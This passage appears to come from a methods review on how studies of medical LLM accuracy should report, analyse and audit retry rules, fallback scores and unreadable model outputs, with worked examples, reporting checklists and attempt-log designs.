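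With the simplest prompt, five of the eight models scored between 38.2% and 39.8%. Unreadable replies could explain these scores, but so could models nearly always answering "temporal lobe". The confidence scores favour the "temporal lobe" explanation, because the paper's formula would give maximum confidence if unreadable replies were replaced with seven zeros, and confidence was lowest with this prompt. A count of the replaced values would settle the question.

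Benchmarks outside medicine routinely use fallback values. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had models rate the relevance of search results on scales as wide as 0 to 10. Their software retried a failed query up to three times, with two seconds between attempts, and then assigned a zero. An appendix describes this rule in a few sentences, more completely than either clinical study that re-prompted describes its own.

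A fallback score of zero is cautious in a search engine, where an unrated document only drops down the list, but the equivalent fallback in a screening study, "No", would be far less cautious.

Multiple-choice benchmarks often give unreadable replies credit for chance instead. *ABCD* describes picking an option at random as the standard fallback. Its proposed method picks the option closest in meaning to the last sentence of the unreadable reply, so there is always a label. *Artifacts or Abduction* gave unreadable replies a score of 0.25 because some of its prompts deliberately left out the question or the answer options, and it seemed unfair to penalize the model for failing to answer them clearly. Marking the unreadable replies wrong did not change the paper's conclusions.

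With four options, a random guess scores 0.25 on average, so a fixed score of 0.25 gives the same average without the random variation. For a clinical task with two labels, the equivalent score would be 0.5, and a model that never produced a usable answer would have an accuracy of 50%.

### Replies that a person has to interpret

Some replies are too irregular for any simple parser. Chen and colleagues examined the outputs of several models by hand across a set of biomedical tasks, and LLaMA 2 13B without worked examples had the worst results. When it assigned cancer-related topics to research abstracts, 32% of its replies didn't address the request and another 22% were in inconsistent formats. One reply was a request for the list of topics. On medical exam questions, 32% of its replies were inconsistent, including some that gave a diagnosis without choosing an option. GPT-4 had no such failures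 on the topic task and only a few missing answers on the exam.

Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced LLaMA's off-task replies on the topic task from 102 to 0 and its inconsistent replies from 69 to 23. Its F1-score rose from 0.13 to 0.31. GPT-4 scored 0.71 with or without the example, so most of the gap between the models remained after most of the formatting problems were gone. The example may also have helped LLaMA understand the task, so the increase in its score can't be attributed entirely to more readable output.

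Chen and colleagues note that irregular replies may need manual review. In one of their examples, a task on how chemicals interact with proteins, the allowed answers were codes such as "CPR:9". A GPT model replied "SUBSTRATE", which they say might refer to CPR:9. A reviewer deciding whether to accept that interpretation should not see the correct answer, and neither should one deciding which replies to retry.

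### What most papers leave out

The studies above report what happened to unreadable replies, but two reviews suggest that medical papers often omit even more basic information about how the researchers queried the model. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 studies from highly ranked clinical journals using MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist of the minimum that a study of LLM accuracy should report. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same checklist and a second one, TRIPOD-LLM, to review 246 radiology studies published through 2024.

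| Share of studies that reported | Ko and colleagues, 159 medical studies | Suh and colleagues, 246 radiology studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of query attempts | 15.7% | 22.8% |
| Temperature or related settings | No separate figure | 16.7% |
| Exact or full prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Whether each query had its own chat session | 34.0% | No separate figure |

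The figures for model version probably differ so much because Suh and colleagues defined it more strictly, requiring the exact version. Their figure for temperature and related settings is slightly uncertain, because the abstract and main table give 16.7% but the text gives 13.8%.

Reporting did not improve in the months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024. Before then, 27.4% of radiology studies gave the number of attempts, compared with 18.0% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The later group covers only about five months, so many of those papers were probably finished before their authors could have read the checklist. The review can't show whether reporting has improved since 2024.

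Neither review measured how many studies used a retry rule. "Number of attempts" mostly refers to planned repetition, such as asking every question three times to see whether the answers agree. Of the 56 radiology studies that gave a number, 51 had repeated their queries, and 42 of those explained how they combined the results. A paper could satisfy this item by reporting three runs per case, without mentioning that the researchers also reran refusals until they got a label. The 22.8% is therefore not the share of studies that reported a retry rule.

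If a paper gives one accuracy figure and no count of undefined outputs, readers can't tell whether the figure was calculated like the 75.0% or the 45.4% from the first step of the licensing exam. Without the temperature, they can't tell whether resending the same prompt could have produced a new answer. Without the full prompt, they can't check whether the model was allowed to answer "unclear".

Whether a retry uses the same chat session or a new one also matters, because the model's input includes its failed reply only in the same session. About two-thirds of the studies that Ko and colleagues reviewed didn't report which they used.

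## How to report, analyse and audit a retry rule

Researchers can complete every item on the main LLM checklists without mentioning that they re-prompted the model until it gave a label. The checklists cover repeated queries and the processing of replies, but none has an item for replies that the parser can't read.

### What the checklists require

Both reviews just described used the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Park, Suh and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* with six items, including one on randomness. Under that item, researchers report how many times they queried the model, how they combined the replies, and why they chose that method. Park, Suh and colleagues warn that without this information, readers can't rule out "cherry-picking favorable results after multiple querying attempts". Their 2025 update, *Minimum Reporting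 Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, extends the checklist to models that researchers reach through an API or run themselves.

GUIDE-LLM is a short general checklist with 14 core items. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has a much longer checklist, with 50 subitems. REFINE, from 2026, takes many of its examples from radiology.

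| Checklist | Repeated queries | Processing of replies | Closest item to undefined outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 | "Number of querying attempts made" | The full experiment script, "if feasible" | None |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Consistency of outputs, as part of an item on prompts and settings | "initial and post-processed output of the LLM" | "how missing and imbalanced data were handled" |
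| REFINE | "how many prompt attempts were made" | Output format and how the study enforced it | "any rejection filters"; "formatting issue" as a type of error |
| GUIDE-LLM | "runs", in a list of parameters | "Any filtering, reformatting, or other post-processing" | None |

The number of attempts describes a retry rule poorly because it varies between patients. With a cap of three attempts, 880 of the thousand hypothetical patients would need one query, 48 would need two and 72 would need three. Reporting only "up to three attempts" would be accurate but would omit that 77 labels came from retries.

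TRIPOD-LLM's item on missing data is grouped with items about data sources, so most authors will probably take it to mean gaps in patients' records. A count of undefined outputs would fit better under the item on the flow of data through the study. Even then, a completed checklist may reveal little. In one published study's copy of the *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* checklist, every entry is a page number or "N/A".

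REFINE comes closest to covering retry rules, since a parser that triggers retries is a rejection filter. But it also lists "validating against a ground truth" among the ways to control output after generation. If a failed validation triggers a retry, the reference labels leak into the accuracy. MI-CLEAR-LLM lists "at least one correct answer across attempts" as a way to combine replies, which has the same effect. Both checklists require studies to disclose such a method, but disclosing it doesn't make the accuracy meaningful.

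Studies should report the retry rule as a separate item. This item should state what triggers a retry, what message the model receives, the maximum number of retries, and what happens when they run out. It should also give the number of undefined outputs of each kind after each attempt, and the accuracy on the first attempt and after the retries.

### Unreadable scans and unreadable replies

The reporting rules for scans and laboratory tests are more explicit. STARD, the standard reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, has separate items for indeterminate results and missing data. Some studies also publish a 3×2 table, which adds a row for unreadable results to the usual four cells. For the earlier example in which failures were more common among diseased patients, the table would be:

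| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Yes | 126 | 78 |
| Model: No | 14 | 706 |
| Undefined | 60 | 16 |

Readers can use this table to calculate sensitivity and specificity however they choose to treat the last row. For example, an intention-to-diagnose analysis counts all 76 in that row as errors.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* compares several ways of handling unreadable scans in 26 studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries. The studies were collected by Schuetz and colleagues, and all reported 3×2 tables. Intention to diagnose gave a lower sensitivity than excluding the unreadable scans. A statistical model that accounted for the patients with unreadable scans gave nearly the same sensitivity and specificity as excluding those patients. This agreement is reassuring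 only if the unreadable scans resembled the readable ones, which can't be determined from the readable scans alone.

The choice can greatly affect a single study's results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* studied patients being considered for a replacement heart valve, and 78 of their 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. Including them lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, but the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. These figures fit a rule that counts every unreadable vessel as diseased, although only about one in ten was. The rule would make sense if patients with an unreadable scan had an invasive test anyway.

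Like a failed scan, an unusable output leaves a patient who still needs care without a result, so excluding that patient makes the test look more useful than it is. But a second CT scan takes time and exposes the patient to more radiation, so nobody repeats it ten times. A second query costs almost nothing, and a team can send thousands overnight without anyone noticing. Repeating the query also gives the model the same note again, while a second scan produces a new image of the patient.

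Because retries are so easy to run, an LLM study should publish its 3×2 table twice, once after the first query and once after the retry rule has run. A single table made after unlimited retries would have zeros in the bottom row, which counts undefined or unparsable outputs.

### Best and worst cases

Researchers can bound the accuracy by calculating it once with all the undefined labels counted as wrong and once with all of them counted as right. After one query for each of the thousand patients, 804 labels are correct and 120 are undefined, so the accuracy lies between 80.4% and 92.4%.

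After three attempts, 846 labels are correct and 43 patients have none, which gives a range of 84.6% to 88.9%. The range is narrower because retries filled in 77 missing labels, and its upper end is lower because 35 of those labels are wrong. Retrying without a cap would reduce the range to a single value, but a narrow range doesn't show whether the recovered labels are correct.

The bounds don't account for sampling error. A team can include it by using the lower confidence limit of the worst case and the upper confidence limit of the best case. For one query, this widens the range to about 77.8–93.9%.

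The extremes are often implausible, so it helps to calculate how accurate the missing labels would have to be to change a conclusion. If a fraction r of the 120 missing labels were right, accuracy would be 80.4% + 12r percentage points. A hospital that requires 85% would need r to be at least 38%. A clinician can judge whether that is realistic by reading a few dozen of the notes.

*Hearsay or Fact?*, the October 2026 study of probability updates, tested its main hypotheses by replacing each missing answer with the value least favourable to the conclusion and recalculating the confidence interval. It upheld the conclusion only if the new interval still supported it. In the three original configurations, only OLMo-2 had any missing answers (3 of 2,600), so the test was easy to pass. Having so few missing answers is ideal, and the study achieved this partly by improving its parser before the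 main run.

Temkit used a similar method to bound the influence of a model's earlier answers between 0.03 and 0.32. The lower bound comes from assuming that every unreadable reply in a fresh conversation would have matched the answer the history favoured, and that every unreadable reply after a history would have gone against it. The upper bound comes from assuming the opposite. The range is wide because 7% of replies were unreadable, which is a lot of missing data for such a small effect.

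*When Synthetic Users Fail* describes its two accuracy figures as bounds, one for valid outputs only and one with invalid outputs counted as failures. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about values, where 40% of outputs were invalid, the figures were 0.27 and 0.16. Only 0.16 is a true bound. It is the lower one, and the upper bound is 0.56, the accuracy if every invalid output had instead been a correct answer. Accuracy on valid outputs falls between the two because it assumes that the missing answers would have been as good as the others. The distinction doesn't threaten the paper's argument about usable predictions. The simple demographic predictors it compares with the models always return an answer, so counting invalid outputs as failures can only increase their lead.

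### Correcting the parser's mistakes

Bounds account for replies that have no label, but a parser can also assign the wrong label. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, corrected for such errors with prediction-powered inference. They tested eight models on travel questions, such as the price of a group booking. The models answered in ordinary sentences, from which another model, Qwen3 30B, extracted the answers. People checked 5,760 of the extractions and found 95% to 99% correct, depending on the task.

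The method subtracts the parser's average error in a hand-checked sample from the accuracy it reports:

corrected accuracy = mean of p over N replies − mean of (p − h) over M checked replies

Here p is 1 if the parser's label for a reply is correct and 0 if not, and h is the same score based on a person's reading of the reply. The 95% interval is the corrected accuracy plus or minus 1.96 × √(s²/M + t²/N), where s² is the variance of p − h in the checked sample and t² is the variance of p.

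Suppose a parser gives an accuracy of 84.6% on 1,000 notes. A person then reads the replies to 200 other notes, drawn at random from the same source. In 8 of them the parser recorded a correct label that the reply didn't contain, and in 2 it missed a correct one. The parser therefore overstates accuracy by an estimated (8 − 2)/200, or 3 points, and the corrected accuracy is 81.6%. The 95% confidence interval widens from about ±2.2 points to ±3.8, because 200 replies give only a rough estimate of the parser's error.

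The parser's accuracy can differ between models, which would bias a comparison. In the travel study it ranged from 93.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6% for Command A. Kartáč and colleagues therefore corrected each combination of model, task and prompt condition separately. Each combination had only 30 checked replies, so a single scoring error could shift the result by 3.3 points. Their main results average across tasks, which reduces this noise.

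In a study with retries, a simple random sample would include too few retried cases. It is better to check all of them, or a large random share, along with a sample of the first-attempt labels. The two groups should be corrected separately and the results combined in proportion to group size. This correction doesn't determine how to score a reply that neither the parser nor a person can read as a label, which still depends on the study's fallback rule.

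### Comparing models that fail at different rates

Two models can change places depending on which cases the comparison includes. Suppose model A gives the thousand patients the results above after one query, and model B always gives a label:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 804 | 830 |
| Wrong | 76 | 170 |
| Undefined | 120 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 patients | 80.4% | 83.0% |
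| Accuracy on the 880 patients whom A labelled | 91.4% | 87.5% |

Because both models labelled the same patients, only the patients for whom exactly one model was right contribute to the difference in accuracy. If only A was right for b patients, only B was right for c patients, and there are n patients in total, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Suppose only A was right for 60 patients and only B was right for 86, and A gave no label for 60 of those 86. B then leads by 2.6 points on all patients (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but A leads by 3.9 points on the 880 patients whom both labelled (1.8 to 5.9).

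Both results are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. A hospital that needs a label for every patient after one query should choose B, while one that can pass the 120 patients to a clinician might prefer A. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would mislead readers who need the other, even if it calculated the interval correctly.

Combining the worst case for one model with the best case for the other also gives bounds on the difference between them. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is between 1.4 and 13.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore stays ahead whatever the missing results would have been, although with 626 assessments a lead of 1.4 points could easily be chance.

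Repeated queries create another problem for confidence intervals, because replies about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. The usual adjustment divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of replies per patient and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between patients. With three replies each from 1,000 patients and an ICC of 0.8, the 3,000 replies are equivalent to about 1,150 independent ones.

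Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Temkit had 8,387 measurements on only 63 test questions, or about 133 per question, with an ICC of 0.066. Temkit calculates that these are equivalent to about 870 independent measurements, which weakens one of the conclusions about the unreadable replies. Temkit emphasises that the effect keeps its direction even under the least favourable assumption, with a t-statistic of −2.33, but that test treats all 8,387 measurements as independent. With 870, the statistic would be about −0.7, which is no evidence of an effect.

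A cluster bootstrap avoids estimating the ICC. The software draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all the notes and attempts for each patient drawn, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, resampling respondents instead of single answers hardly changed the intervals, because at most 7.6% of respondents had answered more than one question. Resampling patients would similarly make little difference in a clinical study with one note per patient and one final label per note, but it does matter when a dataset includes many notes from the same patient, as hospital datasets often do.

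### Matching the rule to the system

Hospitals that use these models will also retry. If a hospital's system allows three attempts, accuracy after three attempts is more relevant than first-attempt accuracy, but the study has to test the rule the hospital will run, with the same parser, retry message, cap and last resort. For the thousand patients, a study that allowed ten attempts would report 86.9%, while a hospital that allowed two would get 83.0%.

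The last resort matters most when it involves people. Suppose the hospital passes every unlabelled note to a clinician. With one query, the clinician reads 120 notes per thousand, and 76 patients get a wrong label from the model. With three attempts, the clinician reads 43 notes, and about 111 patients get a wrong label. The retries save 77 readings but add about 35 errors, and a single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off. Authors could report both numbers under the TRIPOD-LLM items on the intended level of human oversight.

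Some researchers use a model only to label data for their own analysis, not to build a clinical system. In these studies, the run that labels the full dataset is the deployment. If the researchers validate the model on 300 notes, repeatedly retrying failed outputs by hand, and then label 100,000 notes with a script that makes one attempt per note, the validation doesn't measure the quality of the labels they will analyse.

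First-attempt accuracy is still always worth reporting. It helps a hospital with a different retry rule estimate the accuracy it would get, and it shows how much of the final accuracy depends on retries.

### Choosing the rule before the results

A team that sees its results before choosing a retry rule can pick among rules that are all defensible. For the thousand patients, the choice moves the accuracy from 80.4% to 91.4%, and in the comparison of models A and B it determines which model scores higher. A researcher who expects A to be better may, in good faith, dismiss the 120 missing labels as "just formatting problems" when they count against A.

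Temkit's study contains an accidental experiment on this. A computer crashed while testing Qwen3 30B, and two copies of the script then resumed the work at once. They produced a second, independent reply for 2,186 combinations of question and condition. Temkit had to decide which reply to keep:

| Reply kept | Effect for Qwen3 30B | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.10 | No |
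| The last | 0.22 | Yes |
| One at random | 0.17 | Yes |

The prompts and settings were the same, so there is no reason to prefer one set of replies over another. Temkit kept the first, which gave the weakest result for this model, and published all three. A less careful team could have kept the last set, called it the "completed run", and reported a significant finding. Researchers have the same freedom whenever a study has several attempts per case and no rule for which one counts.

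The simplest protection is to fix the rule beforehand. *Hearsay or Fact?* tried its parser on a separate set of 30 items and revised it after looking at the types of format failure but not the models' probabilities. It then froze the plan, prompts, parser and retry rule, and computed a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change. The plan was not in a public registry, so readers have to trust the paper's account of the timing. Medical journals could require registration, but current checklists barely encourage it. TRIPOD-LLM's items on protocols and registration apply only to studies that evaluate a model in a healthcare setting, not to the more common studies that test a model on stored records.

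A pilot has to be large enough to reveal the failures. A team needs about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that affects 1% of notes. The pilot should also include long and complicated notes, and none of its notes should appear in the final test.

If the main run still reveals a new kind of failure, the team can change the rule, but it should apply the new version to every stored reply and publish the results under both versions. Temkit did this with the parser, and the main effect rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on the same replies.

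### A methods paragraph

For the thousand patients, a complete description fits in one paragraph. The breakdown of the failures is invented.

> We sent each of the 1,000 notes to the model in a new session at temperature 1. A program removed code fences and accepted any reply that contained exactly one of the labels Yes and No. After any other reply, including a refusal, we resent the same prompt in a new session with the same settings, up to three attempts in total. We counted notes that still had no label after the third attempt as errors. We finalised this rule after a pilot on 300 other notes, before comparing any label with the reference standard. After the first attempt, 120 notes had no label (74 abstentions, 31 replies with two labels, 11 refusals and 4 truncated replies). Retries produced labels for 77 of these notes, and 42 of those labels were correct. Accuracy was 80.4% on the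 first attempt (95% interval 77.8% to 82.7%) and 84.6% after the retries (82.2% to 86.7%). If the model had labelled the other 43 notes correctly, accuracy would have been 88.9%. The supplement contains both 3×2 tables, the parser and the attempt log.

This isn't a recommendation to use that rule, since resending 74 abstentions until most become a Yes or No is questionable. A reader of this paragraph can object to the rule, but couldn't have seen the problem if the paragraph had said only "We repeated the query for unclear responses."

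### The attempt log

An attempt log has one row for every query, including those that failed. Most research software already has this information but discards it when a retry succeeds.

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Case identifier and attempt number | Count the attempts and find missing or duplicate rows |
| Date, model version and settings | Check whether the model or its settings changed between attempts |
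| Full input, including earlier messages | Tell an identical resubmission from a corrective re-prompt |
| Complete reply and stop reason | Re-read the reply and identify refusals and truncated text |
| Parser version, and its label or reason for rejection | Reproduce every decision to retry |
| Action taken after the reply | Check that the team followed its own rule |
| Reference label, in a separate file | Recalculate the accuracy without exposing the label to people who sort the replies |

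The seed, the number that starts the random draw, is also useful when the model allows one. The duplicate rows in Temkit's data had different seeds, so they were new replies, not copies. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the software derives each seed for the locally run models from the item and attempt number, so a retry can't reuse the first draw. It also sets separate retry limits for format failures and for replies in which the model used a forbidden tool, two causes that can't be told apart in a log that records only "retry".

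Model replies often quote clinical notes, so patient privacy limits what a team can publish. The team could publish the identifiers, labels, parser decisions and stop reasons, and keep the text where approved auditors can read it. It could also publish a hash of each reply, a short code that changes if the text changes, so that those auditors can confirm they have the original. *Hearsay or Fact?* published hashes for this purpose when it couldn't release its raw records.

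### Auditing a finished study

With the log and the reference labels, an outsider can start by counting the cases at each stage. For the thousand patients, the flow diagram reduces to three rows:

| Attempt | Notes sent | Labels obtained | Correct labels | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 880 | 804 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 48 | 26 | 72 |
| 3 | 72 | 29 | 16 | 43 |

The diagram should begin before the first query, because a team can also prevent undefined outputs by removing difficult cases. *Hearsay or Fact?* excluded eight pairs of sentences about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, partly because a model had refused every such item in an early test. The team also had a good ethical reason and disclosed the exclusions, but that model's perfect completion rate applies only to the remaining items. In a hospital study, the equivalent would be to remove notes on sexual assault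 after a pilot and then report that the model never refused.

Next, the auditor recalculates the accuracy under other rules. The log for a cap of three attempts also contains the results for caps of one and two. For each cap, the auditor can drop the failures, count them as errors or assign a fallback value. If none of these calculations reproduces the published figure, the description of the rule is probably incomplete. The auditor can't use the log to determine what a fourth attempt or a different retry message would have done, since both need new queries.

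The auditor should then run a second parser on every first reply, including those that already have a label, because the original parser may have misread some of them. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, a small change to the parser raised the share of OLMo-2's first attempts it could read from 58% to 98.9%. With the original parser, the team would have retried more than 40% of the replies, nearly all of them readable. Where the second parser finds a label in a first reply that the study retried, the auditor can compare it with the label the study recorded. Frequent disagreement would mean that retries had replaced answers the model had already given.

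Software can't judge every reply, so a person should read the retried cases. With only 77 recovered labels, reading them all is practical. The reader should see the note and every reply, but not the reference label, and decide whether the first reply was a format error, a reasonable abstention or a refusal. If most were reasonable abstentions, the retry rule was producing guesses. Having a second reader judge some of the cases would show how subjective these decisions are.

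The study should also report the accuracy of the recovered labels separately. In the example, 91.4% of the first-attempt labels are correct but only 55% of the recovered ones, with an interval of roughly 43% to 65%. The gap doesn't prove that retrying harmed the answers, because the retried notes were all ambiguous. To test the retry message, the team can send it to the model for a random sample of notes that already have a valid label and count how many labels change. If many correct labels change, the wording is pushing the model towards a different answer.

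An auditor who can't query the model can still check whether its failures fell on difficult cases, by comparing another method's accuracy on all cases with its accuracy on those where the model gave a valid output. *When Synthetic Users Fail* contains the figures needed for this. On the questions about values, its simple demographic predictor was right for 38.8% of all cases and 40.4% of those where Haiku gave a valid output. That implies about 36% where Haiku failed, so Haiku's failures may have fallen on slightly harder cases, although the difference could be chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on US attitudes, where 57% of outputs were invalid, the predictor was right for 58.9% of all cases and 58.6% of the valid ones, so there is no sign that the failures fell on harder cases.
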